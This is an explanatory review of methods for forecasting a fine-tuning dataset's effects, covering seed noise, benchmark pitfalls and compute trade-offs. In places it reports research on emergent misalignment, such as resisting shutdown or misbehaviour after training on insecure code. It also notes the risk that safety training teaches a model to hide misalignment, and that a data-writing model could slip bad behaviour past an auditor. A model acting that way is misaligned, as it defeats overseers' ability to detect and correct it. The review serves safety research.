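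Ye and colleagues compared how well people and models predict the effects of training data. Machine-learning researchers looked at small datasets and chose which of eight behaviours each one would cause. Most datasets caused several, so a random choice would be right half the time. The 21 researchers who passed an attention check were right 63% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol 86%.

One common answer accounts for much of the model's lead. Someone who always answered "resisting shutdown" would have been right for 67% of the datasets, more often than the researchers were. GPT-5.6 Sol usually gave this answer when it did not name the behaviour that a dataset was designed to cause. If only the designed behaviour counts as correct, GPT-5.6 Sol still leads clearly, with 57% right compared with 21% for the researchers and 12.5% for guessing. The 57% is not a measure of its general accuracy, because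 Ye and colleagues chose the datasets partly by how hard they were for GPT-5.6 models to predict.

GPT-5.6 Sol did no better than guessing when it answered the questions from Chen and colleagues directly. This may be because the task differed from the one in the comparison with researchers, where the forecaster knew that each dataset caused at least one behaviour on a short list and only had to pick a likely one. A team screening its own data doesn't know whether there will be any side effect, and has to judge whether it will be large enough to matter.

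### Putting the training examples in the prompt

Another approach is to put some of the training examples in the target model's prompt, as if they were earlier parts of the conversation, and then ask an unrelated question. The model's answer serves as the forecast of what it would say after fine-tuning, so there is no need to ask for an explicit prediction. This requires no training, and language models are good at continuing a pattern from a few examples.

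A model can generalize differently from examples in its prompt than from the same examples in training. Fine-tuning on insecure code can make a model misbehave in ordinary conversation, but putting insecure code in the prompt usually does not, so a team that forecasts from the prompt would miss the problem. A forecast from the prompt can also overestimate what training will teach. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) tested models on invented information that they could not have seen in pre-training, and found that they sometimes drew broader conclusions from it in the prompt than after fine-tuning.

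### Teaching a model to predict its own generalization

Researchers have tried to correct this mismatch by training the model to answer as its fine-tuned version would. In one preliminary experiment, they fine-tuned copies of a model, each on bad advice in a different field, such as careers or finance, and recorded how each copy answered questions in other fields. They then put examples of the bad advice in the original model's prompt and trained it to reproduce the matching copy's answers. With 50 fields for training and 50 held out, this gave 2,500 combinations to learn from.

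A 4-billion-parameter model learned to predict how harmful the fine-tuned copies' answers would be, including for new fields. It did better than the untrained model with the same prompts, and better than forecasts that ignored either the training field or the question field. A 0.5-billion-parameter model did not, partly because the training field hardly affected its behaviour. The method also had some success predicting how training on one trivial preference changes others.

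These were fairly easy cases. Anyone who has seen bad career advice lead to bad financial advice could guess that bad legal advice might do the same. The researchers wanted to test the method on effects that people do not expect, but could not reproduce them in models with up to 14 billion parameters. The method also needs many completed fine-tuning runs before it can make its first forecast.

Training a model to predict itself can also change the behaviour it is supposed to predict. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) fine-tuned models to predict their own tendency to agree with statements. They became much better at predicting how they had behaved before this training, but the training had also shifted their behaviour. Accuracy on the old behaviour therefore overstated how well they could predict their current behaviour, and a fair test has to measure the behaviour again after the training.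 On a separate test of discrimination, the models' self-predictions improved partly because their behaviour had become more typical, and a forecast that used the average of other models improved too.

The hospital team could avoid this problem by training one copy of its model as the forecaster and fine-tuning a second copy on only the clinical data. The forecaster would then have to predict the second copy's behaviour.

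## How is a forecast tested against real runs?

A published accuracy figure shows how well a forecaster predicted the results of other people's runs. It helps the hospital team only if those runs were as unfamiliar to the forecaster as the team's ten datasets would be, and if the forecaster predicts better than the team could without it.

### What the forecaster has seen before

The easiest test holds out some runs but leaves other versions of the same datasets in the records used to build the forecaster. TuneAhead's random split is an example. Suppose final scores vary with a standard deviation of 8 points between dataset sources and 3 points between versions from the same source. A forecaster that learned only the average score for each source would have an RMSE of 3 points and an R² of 1 − 9/73 = 0.88 on new versions from familiar sources. On new sources, it could only predict the overall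 average, so its RMSE would be 8.5 points and its R² would be 0.

Stricter tests hold out more:

| What is new in the test | What the team learns from it | What can still make the forecaster look too good |
|---|---|---|
| Only the runs | Whether it can judge a resized or cleaned version of familiar data | It may recognise the dataset |
| The datasets | Whether it can judge unfamiliar data for a familiar model | It may know how this model usually responds |
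| The models | Whether it can predict how familiar data will affect a new model | It may know what the data did to other models |
| Datasets and models | Whether it can judge unfamiliar data for an unfamiliar model | Its builders may adjust it after seeing the results |
| Runs that nobody has started | Whether it can predict a result that nobody knows | Its builders may publish only the successful forecasts |

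The choice of test can change which method looks best. Chen and colleagues compared several formulas for combining their four inputs. On new datasets but familiar models, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.92 and more flexible formulas reached 0.95. When the models were also new, the regression scored 0.79 and the flexible formulas 0.74 to 0.77. Some of the drop may be because the first test included only three datasets, which could have been easier. But a team that relied on the first test would have chosen a formula that does worse on new models. Chen and colleagues avoided this by leaving out one familiar model at a time, which put the regression narrowly first at 0.80.

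They also found that one of the six harmless datasets used to set the threshold for a "yes" was in the test data. Recalculating the threshold without it changed 8 of the 426 test answers and raised the AUROC only from 0.797 to 0.799.

A language model used as a forecaster may have read about the test runs during its own training. For the main test sets in Tea Leaves, Zhao and colleagues published a hash, a short code computed from the files, before evaluating any model. The hash shows that nobody changed the questions afterwards, but it doesn't rule out that a model saw a public run in training. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) addresses this problem by asking models to predict benchmark scores that were published only after their training data ended. The models still gave useful signals about which benchmarks would be harder, but they had difficulty predicting exact scores.

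Researchers can also write down a forecast before the run. In their work on Greek reasoning, Kirouane and Petrocheilos predicted that 15,607 training examples chosen for well-structured reasoning would beat the same number chosen at random by more than 2 points. The scores were 69.5 and 69.0, so the prediction failed. Without the written margin, they could easily have counted the half-point lead as a success. But the result doesn't show that the selection is useless, because single runs were too noisy to reliably detect a 2-point gain. They measured a standard deviation of 4.4 points across seeds, which means the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 6.2 points.

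### Many questions about a few datasets

Chen and colleagues' benchmark has more than 5,000 questions but only 32 datasets, and the 426 questions in its final test concern nine of them. If a dataset makes a model broadly misaligned, the correct answer to many questions about it is "yes", so a forecaster gets many of them right or wrong together, depending on whether it judges the dataset correctly.

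A standard formula gives the number of independent questions that would make an average equally certain:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of questions, m is the number per dataset, and ρ is the correlation between a forecaster's results on two questions about the same dataset. The test has about 47 questions per dataset. Its 426 questions would be equivalent to about 29 independent ones if ρ were 0.3, and to nine if ρ were 1. Adding datasets would increase this equivalent number, but adding failure modes would barely change it.

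The published standard error of the AUROC, about 0.027, treats all 426 questions as independent. When Chen and colleagues allowed for similar results within each failure mode in their open-ended audit of GPT-4.1, the error margins became 2.6 to 3.3 times wider. The same increase would raise the AUROC's standard error to between 0.07 and 0.09. An AUROC of 0.80 would still be clearly better than guessing, but its advantage over a competing score of 0.76 would be uncertain. Zhao and colleagues handle related runs more carefully by keeping runs that share part of their training history on the same side of the split and resampling whole groups of such runs when they calculate error margins.

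### Comparison with a constant forecast

Suppose an outcome occurs in a share p of cases and a forecaster predicts the same probability q every time. Its Brier score is

B = p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

In Chen and colleagues' test, p is about 0.22, so always predicting 22% gives an error of 0.22 × 0.78 = 0.172. Their best forecaster scored 0.134, which is 22% lower. GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four inputs, scored 0.206, which is 20% worse than the constant forecast.

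The constant forecast gains little from using the test's own base rate, which nobody knows beforehand. The rate in the training runs was 24.6%, and predicting that every time would add only (0.22 − 0.246)² = 0.0007 to the score.

Chen and colleagues' forecaster, with its 22% reduction, scored almost the same as a well-calibrated forecaster would if it gave half of the cases a probability of 3% and the other half 41%. Such a forecaster would separate safer cases from riskier ones, but most of the riskier cases would still turn out to be a "no".

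The hospital team should also compare the forecaster's predictions with predictions based on simple information the team already has. Chen and colleagues' forecaster had an error of 0.148 without reading the dataset, and reading it reduced that error by only about 9%.

### The range of outcomes

R² compares a forecaster's errors with the spread of the outcomes, so the two published figures reveal that spread:

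standard deviation = RMSE / √(1 − R²)

Luo and colleagues compared TuneAhead with an extrapolated loss curve, which had an RMSE of 7.43 points and an R² of 0.81. Dividing the RMSE by √(1 − R²) gives the standard deviation of the actual results, which is 7.43/√0.19, or about 17 points.

The next table shows how often each of two forecasters would put a pair of runs in the right order, assuming independent, normally distributed errors of the same size for good and bad runs:

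| True difference between the runs | RMSE of 7.43 (extrapolated loss curve) | RMSE of 1.47 (TuneAhead) |
|---|---|---|
| 17 points | 95% | Nearly 100% |
| 3 points | 61% | 93% |
| 1 point | 54% | 68% |

The extrapolated loss curve would reliably distinguish a ruined model from a sound one, but it would be little better than chance for choosing between two sound models. TuneAhead's 1-point row matters most to a team with ten decent datasets.

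### How large is seed noise?

Researchers knew about seed noise in fine-tuning before today's large models existed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which Dodge and colleagues fine-tuned BERT models 2,100 times, changing only the random seeds, and got substantially different results. The initial values of the new parameters and the order of the data contributed about equally to the variation.

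The size of the noise varies greatly between tasks. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, the standard deviation across five seeds was 4.3 points on one test and 0.3 on another (variances of 18.22 and 0.07). The tests with less variation may have had larger training sets or simpler distinctions to learn. In an extreme recent case from *Projected Distillation* (2026), three runs of one recipe with different training seeds scored 74.9%, 31.1% and 68.8% on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. Sampling new answers from one of these models would give an error margin for that model, but it would not show that another training run could score less than half as much.

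Such noise can look like a real trend. Hoque and Hossain (2026), in *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to pick the one true statement about an image from three. With their original seed, raising the number of training examples from 2,000 to 2,348 and then 2,600 lowered the error rate from 4.9% to 3.9% and then 3.5%. The first drop was statistically significant when they accounted only for the choice of test questions. They then trained at each size with three new seeds, and the average error rates were 3.97%, 4.03% and 4.07%. A correct forecast of no benefit from the extra data would have looked wrong against the original runs.

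Behaviour can also vary between seeds. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained Llama-3.1-70B on insecure code, it became more misaligned than its secure-code copy by 0.99 points with one seed, which was not significant, and by 2.06 points with the other, which was. Three of the 12 open models, including this one, showed a significant effect with only one seed. Suppose each of those three has an even chance of showing a significant effect in any run, two models always show one, and seven never do. A forecaster that knew these probabilities exactly would still have a Brier score of 3 × 0.25/12 ≈ 0.06.

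Few behavioural benchmarks measure this noise. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* covers 104 combinations of model and dataset, but its error margins leave out the variation between training runs because repeating every run would have taken too much compute. Chen and colleagues estimated that sampling new answers from the same models would change 2.2% of their test outcomes, and 5.9% of the "yes" outcomes. Retraining the models could change more outcomes.

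### Seed noise as a limit on accuracy

Suppose the average scores of the team's ten datasets would have a standard deviation of τ, and single runs scatter around those averages with a standard deviation of σ. Even a forecaster that knew every average exactly could be expected to reach an R² of only about

R²_max = τ² / (τ² + σ²/k)

where k is the number of runs averaged to measure each outcome. With τ = 3 and σ = 4.4, the limit is 0.32 for single runs, 0.58 for averages of three runs and 0.82 for averages of ten.

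The same reasoning gives a rough upper limit on the seed noise in TuneAhead's runs. Its RMSE of 1.47 points includes whatever noise remains in the three-seed averages, so the typical seed noise of a single run should be at most 1.47 × √3 = 2.5 points, well below the 4.4 points in the Greek experiment. The noise could be somewhat larger if the trial runs shared seeds with the full runs, because the forecaster's inputs would then contain part of that noise.

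Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, found evidence of such a limit in pre-training. They used small models to predict the scores of a 13-billion-parameter model on 30 benchmarks. The errors were generally larger on benchmarks where the large model's score fluctuated more near the end of training, with a correlation of 0.65. They argue that an error smaller than this fluctuation can only be luck. In a separate test, they used small models to rank 25 sets of training data for a larger one. The ratio of the spread of scores between datasets to the noise had a correlation of 0.79 with the share of pairs of datasets ordered correctly. Neither the spread nor the noise alone showed which benchmarks would give the right order.

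### How many repeats are enough?

Three runs give only a very rough estimate of seed noise. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that their estimate of 4.4 points has a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. The table shows how the interval would narrow if more runs gave the same estimate, assuming normally distributed scores:

| Runs with different seeds | 95% interval for the true standard deviation |
|---|---|
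| 3 | 2.3 to 27.7 points |
| 6 | 2.7 to 10.8 points |
| 10 | 3.0 to 8.0 points |
| 20 | 3.3 to 6.4 points |

A laboratory can estimate σ² by running each of 20 configurations twice, instead of repeating one configuration many times. The estimate is half the average squared difference within the pairs. If the noise is similar for all 20 configurations, this estimate is about as precise as one from 21 runs of a single configuration.

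Comparing two datasets can require even more runs. To detect a true difference of Δ, a team needs about

n = 2 ( (z_α + z_β) σ / Δ )²

runs on each dataset. For a 5% risk of a false alarm, z_α is 1.96, and for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, z_β is 0.84. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons on reinforcement learning, gives the results for a seed noise of 5 points. A 5-point gain needs 16 runs per version, a 3-point gain needs 44, and a 2-point gain needs about 99.

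The number of runs needed depends on the square of σ, so it is more uncertain than σ itself. With six runs, the upper end of the interval for σ is about four times the lower end, so the number of runs needed varies by a factor of about 15. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), which bases its estimates for speech models on six seeds, therefore takes a requirement of 94 runs to mean only that more runs are needed than anyone will train.

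Heineman and colleagues find noisy benchmarks without extra runs by measuring how much scores fluctuate between the last checkpoints of a single run. They trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters each, ten with different initial values and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks with large differences between seeds also tended to have large fluctuations between checkpoints. But *What Broke & Why* warns against using these fluctuations as σ in the formula. In the Greek experiment, a run could have held steady near 76 at the end even though another seed finished at 68.7.

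Testing a forecaster takes fewer repeat runs per dataset than comparing two datasets does, because the seed noise partly averages out over many datasets. If the seed noise in single runs is 4 points and a forecaster's RMSE against those runs is 5, its RMSE against the true averages is about √(25 − 16) = 3 points. A laboratory with enough compute for 60 test runs will therefore usually learn more from one run on each of 60 datasets than from three runs on each of 20, as long as it has a separate estimate of the noise.

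### The effect of choosing the best forecast

A team that picks the dataset with the highest forecast can be disappointed even if it has an accurate figure for the forecasts' average error. Suppose 100 candidate datasets would produce scores with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the forecasts have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The forecasts then have a standard deviation of √(1 + 2.25) ≈ 1.8 points. The highest of 100 normally distributed values is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, so the highest forecast would be about 4.5 points above average.

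Much of that lead comes from a lucky error. The expected true lead is

4.5 × 1/(1 + 2.25) = 1.4 points

The dataset with the highest actual score would be about 2.5 points above average. Choosing by forecast is much better than choosing at random, but the team would get less than a third of the forecast gain. If the hospital team chose four of its ten datasets this way, under the same assumptions, the four would average 1.6 points above the mean in the forecasts but only 0.5 in actual scores.

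The forecasts can be corrected by shrinking each one towards the average, which here means multiplying its difference from the average by 0.31. Fitting a forecaster to past runs normally builds in this shrinkage, but by the amount that suits those runs. If the past runs had a standard deviation of 17 points, as TuneAhead's did, the right factor for them would be 289/(289 + 2.25) = 0.99. A forecaster fitted to them would hardly shrink its forecasts, and would be far too optimistic about the best of 100 similar datasets.

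Choosing the best finished run has the same effect. The model that Hoque and Hossain trained on 2,600 examples had the lowest error rate of 16 runs, at 3.5% (35 errors on 1,000 test questions). The three repeats with new seeds averaged 4.07%, about the same as the other training set sizes. The original score was accurate for that model, but it was a poor forecast for another run of the same recipe.

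### Choices made after seeing the result

Builders can select settings in the same way. Suppose a method has nine settings, and their forecasts are spread evenly within 20 points of the real outcome. On average, a setting chosen beforehand misses by 10 points, and the closest of the nine misses by 2. Reporting the closest one would make a useless method look accurate. Builders can prevent this by fixing their settings before the test, as Luo and colleagues did with TuneAhead's 55% threshold for success.

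The choice of test questions can matter just as much. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the researchers in the original study chose the eight standard questions for emergent misalignment because of the interesting behaviour they produced. The misalignment rate was 20% on these questions but 6% on 48 questions the researchers had fixed beforehand. A forecast of 6% would therefore be far too low for the first set but exactly right for the second.

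A repeatable result may still not measure what the team cares about. In Kirouane and Petrocheilos's experiments, all 12 fine-tuned models they checked seemed to have lost some commonsense, with a deficit of 3.0 points. When the researchers asked the same questions in a restricted answer format, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points. A forecaster trained on the original scores could have accurately predicted a loss that reflected how the models write their answers rather than their commonsense.

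*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) raises a similar concern about misalignment. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to reverse emergent misalignment almost at once, but the models could become misaligned again after the researchers evened out a superficial property of the data without changing its meaning. The paper suggests that some of the measured misalignment may reflect such properties of the data and the choice of evaluation. A team can guard against this by measuring an important outcome in two ways, such as with multiple-choice questions and in open conversation, and testing the forecast against both.

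### Data chosen to satisfy the forecast

The more versions of a dataset a team compares, the more the best forecast tends to overestimate the result. If the team generated 10,000 versions instead of 100, with the same spread and forecast errors as before, the best forecast would be about 6.9 points above average and the expected true lead would be 2.1 points. The overestimate would grow from 3.1 points to 4.8, although the chosen dataset would still be better, on average, than one chosen from 100.

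A search can also make the data worse if it finds changes that raise the forecast without improving what the model learns. For example, a forecaster may have learned that duplicates lead to low scores. Rewording every duplicate would lower the measured duplicate rate but add no new information. The duplicate rate predicted results in past runs partly because nobody had tried to lower it this way.

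Chen and colleagues suggest that a forecaster of behaviour could one day serve as the reward for training a model that writes fine-tuning data. This could hide a danger, because the model would get the same reward for leaving bad behaviour out as for writing it in a form that the auditor misses. Their existing filter stops only when no forecast shows a raised risk, so a low final forecast is not evidence that the filter worked, and only training on the filtered data can provide that evidence.

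A team that trains only on its highest-ranked datasets also won't learn whether the forecaster was wrong about the rest. The hospital team could train on its top four and on one dataset picked at random from the other six. One such run would prove little because of seed noise, but over many projects these runs would show how often the forecaster rejects good data.

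## When does a forecast save more than it costs?

An imperfect forecaster can be worth using if it prevents enough wasted training. An accurate one can still cost more than it saves, because forecasting takes compute and many forecasters learn from past runs that someone had to carry out. If every cost is measured in full training runs, a forecaster pays for itself when

n(1 − s) > n·f + n·m·v + B

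The team has n candidate runs and trains only the share s that the forecaster approves, so the left side is the training it avoids. On the right, f is the cost of forecasting one candidate, m is the share of candidates that the forecaster rejects but that would have been good, and v is the value of each good model lost this way. B is the cost of the past runs needed to build the forecaster.

Suppose the hospital team had a perfect forecaster, and four of the team's ten datasets were good. The team could skip the runs on the other six. If each forecast took 5% as much compute as a run, the ten forecasts would take half a run's compute, so the forecaster would save compute overall only if building it had taken less than 5.5 runs' worth.

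### TuneAhead's savings

Luo and colleagues calculated what a team would save by screening their test runs with TuneAhead, which combines properties of the dataset with a 100-step trial run. The team trains a candidate only if its forecast score reaches a chosen threshold:

| Threshold | Compute saved | Good runs kept | Candidates trained | Candidates that would pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51.6% | 96.0% | 43.4% | 44.0% |
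| 55% | 58.4% | 94.5% | 36.1% | 38.2% |
| 60% | 67.4% | 91.3% | 27.6% | 30.3% |
| 65% | 77.3% | 88.0% | 17.7% | 19.1% |
| 70% | 86.2% | 84.0% | 8.8% | 2.9% |

At the 55% threshold, the team avoids 63.9 of every 100 runs. The net saving is 58.4 runs, so the forecasts must use as much compute as the other 5.5 runs. This roughly fits the measured times, since a full run takes about 3 GPU-hours and a trial run takes 7.8 minutes, or 4.3% as long.

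Luo and colleagues also give an example with ten candidates, four of them good, in which screening cuts the total from about 30 GPU-hours to 18.7. Four runs at 3 GPU-hours each, plus ten forecasts at 5% of a run each, would take 13.5 GPU-hours. Luo and colleagues may have assumed that some bad runs pass the screen, or that successful runs take longer.

The compute saving does not account for the good runs that the team loses. At the 55% threshold, the team loses 5.5% of the 38.2 good runs, or about 2.1 per 100 candidates. Screening stops being worthwhile if each lost model is worth more than 58.4/2.1 = 28 training runs. If a GPU-hour costs $2, that is about $170, and a useful clinical model could easily be worth more. But the relevant figure is the value of one additional good model, which falls quickly once the team has several. A hospital that needs only one good model loses very little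 when it still has 36 to choose from.

Compute used per good model is a better measure of a forecaster than total compute saved, because a forecaster that rejected every candidate would save about 95% of the compute but yield no good models. Without screening, the team trains 2.6 candidates for each good one. With TuneAhead at the 55% threshold, it uses the equivalent of about 1.2 training runs per good model, including the compute for the forecasts.

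The saving also depends on how many candidates are bad. If 90% of candidates were good, even a perfect forecaster would avoid only ten runs in 100, and the forecasts would use the equivalent of about five runs.

Small datasets also reduce the saving, because the trial run has a fixed length. TuneAhead's collection includes datasets of 500 examples and batches of 32, which together give 16 steps per epoch. A 100-step trial would then last more than six epochs, which could be longer than the run the team planned.

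A team can spend less on forecasts by using trial runs only where they might change its decision. Luo and colleagues suggest starting with a forecast from the static features and adding a trial run when that forecast is uncertain or close to the threshold. About 14% of their test runs ended within 5 points of the 55% threshold. If a similar share of the static forecasts fell in that range, the average cost of trial runs per candidate would drop from 4.3% of a full run to about 0.6%. The team would misjudge a few more candidates, because the static forecasts have a typical error of 3.5 points.

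### Paying for the past runs

These savings don't account for B. At 3 GPU-hours each, TuneAhead's 1,300 runs would take about 3,900 GPU-hours. Screening at the 55% threshold saves 1.75 GPU-hours per candidate, so a team would have to screen about 2,200 candidates to save that much. Each recorded score is an average over three seeds. If that required three full runs per record, the collection took 11,700 GPU-hours, and the team would have to screen about 6,700 candidates.

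The team has to screen all these candidates while the forecaster is still valid, and a different target model may need new records. If the team changed models every year and had to rebuild the whole collection each time, it would need to screen about six candidates a day to break even on the version that uses less compute. The hospital team, with ten candidates, would recover about 17.5 of the 3,900 GPU-hours.

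A smaller collection of runs takes less compute but makes the forecasts less accurate. With 400 runs, a team would break even after about 700 candidates if the saving per candidate stayed the same. But TuneAhead's typical error was more than three times as large on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for which it had only 400 runs. With less accurate forecasts, the team would reject more good runs or approve more bad ones.

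A laboratory can build a forecaster with almost no extra compute from runs it did for other reasons, if it kept the datasets, settings and final scores. If it did not record the gradients during the first 100 steps, it can repeat just those steps. Doing this for 1,300 runs would take about as much compute as 65 full runs, and screening about 110 candidates would save that much. If the laboratory kept the tuned models, it can also test them again to build a forecaster for a different outcome, as Luo and colleagues did with TruthfulQA.

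Some records are public. Zhao and colleagues took the reinforcement-learning runs in Tea Leaves from more than 20 repositories published by laboratories and researchers. Chen and colleagues released the data behind their forecaster of misaligned behaviour. The forecaster's accuracy improved little after about 1,000 training questions. One fine-tuning run can supply 16 of these questions, one for each failure mode, so 1,000 questions could come from as few as 63 runs. A team would probably need more runs, because questions about the same run provide overlapping information.

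### Forecasts that need no past runs

Data2Behavior, which adds a dataset's average activations to the target model, needs no collection of past runs. Wang and colleagues compared its GPU time with that of fine-tuning:

| Target model | Hidden preference in the data | Fine-tuning | Forecast | Forecast as a share of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Panda | 2,519 seconds | 449 seconds | 18% |
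| Qwen3-14B | New York City | 1,708 seconds | 459 seconds | 27% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Panda | 7,371 seconds | 708 seconds | 10% |
| Gemma-3-12B | New York City | 5,643 seconds | 657 seconds | 12% |

With the first of these datasets, the forecasts would save compute only if the team rejected more than 18% of its candidates. The two forecasts for Qwen took almost the same time, although fine-tuning on the New York data was about a third faster. Most of the forecasting time is probably spent answering the test questions, which takes no longer for a larger dataset, so the saving should be greater for longer fine-tuning runs.

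The method may take longer than these times suggest, because it also requires choosing an injection strength. If 459 seconds covers only one strength, trying four would take longer than fine-tuning on the New York data. Accuracy is the larger problem. For the four hidden preferences tested on Qwen, the forecasts were barely closer to the real outcomes than a forecast of no change. If a forecast doesn't improve the team's choice of runs, it wastes compute, even if it uses very little.

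A team can also save compute by starting every run and stopping the unpromising ones. If the hospital team trained on all ten datasets for 20% of the planned steps and continued with the best four, it would use the compute of 4 + 6 × 0.2 = 5.2 full runs. This would save 48% and require no past records, while a perfect forecaster that uses 5% of a run per candidate would save 55%.

The same comparison makes TuneAhead's collection of past runs harder to justify. Stopping the same 63.9% of candidates after a fifth of training would save 51.1% of the compute, only 7.3 points less than TuneAhead. If early results identified bad runs equally well, TuneAhead would have to screen about 18,000 candidates before that difference made up for the compute used to collect the past runs. Early results may be less reliable than TuneAhead's predictions. Zhao and colleagues tested forecasts of training curves,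 but apart from two pilot studies, they left decisions about stopping runs to future work.

### How long should a trial run be?

A longer trial run gives a better forecast but costs more. In *A Risk Decomposition Framework*, Luo and colleagues look for the best compromise. They build on their division of the expected squared error into L_int, which would remain even after the whole run, and a part that shrinks with observation, roughly as K c^(−α) after c steps. In full, the division is

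L(c) = E[Var(R | I_∞)] + E[Var(R | I_c) − Var(R | I_∞)]

R is the final score, I_c is what the forecaster knows after c steps, and I_∞ is what it would know after the whole run. Var(R | I) measures how much the score could still vary given that information. L_int is the first term.

The power law comes from the randomness of future training steps. A step with learning rate η adds variance in proportion to η². If the learning rate falls as c^(−ρ), the total variance from future steps falls as c^(−(2ρ − 1)), so α = 2ρ − 1. With ρ = 0.75, α is 0.5, and making the trial four times as long halves the remaining variance.

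Luo and colleagues prove this only as a lower limit on the uncertainty, far into a long run and under idealized conditions. Real fine-tuning ends after a fixed number of steps, and at that point this part of the uncertainty is zero because no steps remain. The formula therefore can't hold near the end of a run.

To find the best length, let λ be the compute per step and γ the number that converts compute into an equivalent amount of squared error. The team wants to minimize

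L_int + K c^(−α) + γλc

At the minimum, the derivative is zero, which gives

αK c^(−α−1) = γλ, so c* = (αK/γλ)^(1/(α+1))

Luo and colleagues wrote on a conference poster that the trial should continue while the drop in uncertainty is worth the extra compute. The length of the trial has no effect on L_int, so L_int does not appear in the answer.

Suppose α = 1, K = 100 and γλ = 0.01, so the team considers another step worthwhile if it lowers the expected squared error by at least 0.01. The best length is then √(100/0.01) = 100 steps, where the removable error is 1 and the compute adds another 1, for a total of 2. At either 50 or 200 steps the total is 2.5, so a moderate mistake in the length does little harm.

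If α is 0.2 instead, the best length rises to about 560 steps, because the uncertainty falls more slowly. But at α = 0.01, the best length is only about 95 steps, because each additional step adds almost no information. So a low α does not always call for a long trial, although Luo and colleagues generally associate the two.

A team rarely knows K or α, but it can measure its forecaster's error with and without a trial run. A 100-step trial run reduced TuneAhead's mean squared error from 12.3 to 2.2. The team then has to decide whether that improvement is worth 4.3% of a run for each candidate.

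### Testing the theory

Luo and colleagues use α and L_int to sort tasks into three groups. They call tasks like judging film reviews "static-sufficient", because a trial run adds little, and tasks like GSM8K "dynamic-critical", because they need longer trials. Tasks with a large L_int, such as those with unreliable labels, are "noise-dominant".

They tested this on five benchmarks with models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows how their results changed with the length of the trial:

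| Trial length | Tasks placed in the same group as in the full analysis | Remaining uncertainty | Time relative to 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 steps | 69% | 29.8% | 0.16 |
| 50 steps | 78% | 22.1% | 0.52 |
| 100 steps | 90% | 11.5% | 1.00 |
| 200 steps | 90% | 9.7% | 1.71 |

Going from 100 to 200 steps took 71% more time and did not improve the grouping. TuneAhead also found that a longer trial hardly improved the forecasts.

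The experiments are weaker evidence for the power law. Luo and colleagues estimated the uncertainty from the spread of outcomes across repeated runs, not from a forecaster's error. They describe these outcomes as final scores, but the spread of final scores should not depend on the length of the trial, because observing a run for longer does not change its final score. If they measured scores at the end of each trial, the spread would start near zero, since every run starts from the same model, and could grow as training continued.

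Luo and colleagues also adjusted the uncertainty curves so they never rose, and left out the first one or two points to get a roughly straight line on logarithmic scales. Both choices make a power law look more likely. The differences between the groups also result partly from how the tasks were grouped, which was by the fitted values of α and L_int. A more independent finding is that trial-run information improved forecasts mainly for the dynamic-critical tasks. A direct test of the power law would measure a forecaster's errors on held-out runs at several trial lengths.

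### Is there an intrinsic limit?

Luo and colleagues call L_int the "intrinsic limit" and attribute it to causes such as noisy labels and a poor match between the data and the model. But L_int is the uncertainty that remains after the whole run, when the team can test the tuned model. Noisy labels may have lowered the model's score or made the score depend more on the seed, but the finished model already reflects both effects.

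Their derivation also supports this. They write the outcome as R(θ_∞, ζ), where θ_∞ is the final parameters and ζ is randomness unrelated to the optimization. Once θ_∞ is fixed, only ζ can change the score, and for a fixed test ζ is little more than evaluation noise.

This noise can be small. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and the model answers each one correctly with a probability of either 90% or 10%. Sampling one answer per question gives the score a standard deviation of about 0.95 points, and averaging ten answers per question reduces it to 0.3. The three Greek-reasoning runs, by contrast, differed by up to 7.7 points because of their seeds. Those differences were measurable after training, but a forecaster could not have known them beforehand.

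The limit that Luo and colleagues estimated probably includes more than evaluation noise. They extrapolated it from trials of limited length, so it can include uncertainty that the rest of the run would resolve. What a team should do about a "noise-dominant" task therefore depends on where the uncertainty comes from. Sampling more answers would reduce evaluation noise, but observing the run for longer would not. If the uncertainty comes from the seed, the team could observe the run for longer or train with several seeds and keep the best model.

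### Avoiding a harmful model

Besides saving compute, a forecast can prevent a harmful model from being trained. A test after training can only detect such a model, and Wang and colleagues point out that the harm may already have happened by then. To include this benefit, a team can add n·d·H to the left side of the inequality, where d is the share of candidates that the forecaster correctly rejects as harmful, and H is the harm each of those models would do before tests caught it, expressed in training runs. If H is large enough, a forecast can be worthwhile even if it takes more compute than the run itself.

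H depends mostly on what the model can do before anyone tests it. If the hospital team fine-tunes a chatbot on an isolated server, tests it and deletes it if it fails, H is close to zero. H could be much higher for a model that can run code or control other systems during training. Chen and colleagues are particularly concerned about automated AI research, where AI systems may run fine-tuning experiments without a person checking the results.

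Repairing a harmful model after training also carries risks. Chen and colleagues warn that repeated safety training can fit a model to the tests that revealed the problem, and may even teach it to hide its misalignment. Revising the dataset before training avoids these risks, but only if the forecast identifies the problem.

Current forecasts would still miss many harmful datasets. On questions with equal numbers of yes and no outcomes, Chen and colleagues' forecaster was right about 70% of the time. Suppose it catches 70% of harmful datasets and wrongly flags 30% of harmless ones. If 22 out of 100 datasets were harmful, it would reject about 15 of those and 23 of the harmless ones. About seven of the 61 approved datasets would be harmful, so the team would still have to test every tuned model.

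The evidence is also thinnest for reinforcement learning, where H could be highest because a model may act in an environment while it trains. Chen and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning.

Building the forecaster has a safety drawback, because Chen and colleagues had to create misaligned models to learn which datasets produce them. A developer could learn from weaker models, as they did, and accept some misaligned weak models to avoid creating a more capable one later. With the released data, other teams do not have to repeat all of this work.

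Forecasts could also help outside auditors, who often cannot run the training themselves. Chen and colleagues mention Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project under which developers would publish their training data but keep the model's parameters private. An auditor could then use a forecast to question a dataset before the developer trained on it. The forecast would have to work without the model's activations. Chen and colleagues' method does, but the auditor would still need the developer to report how often the target model misbehaves before training.
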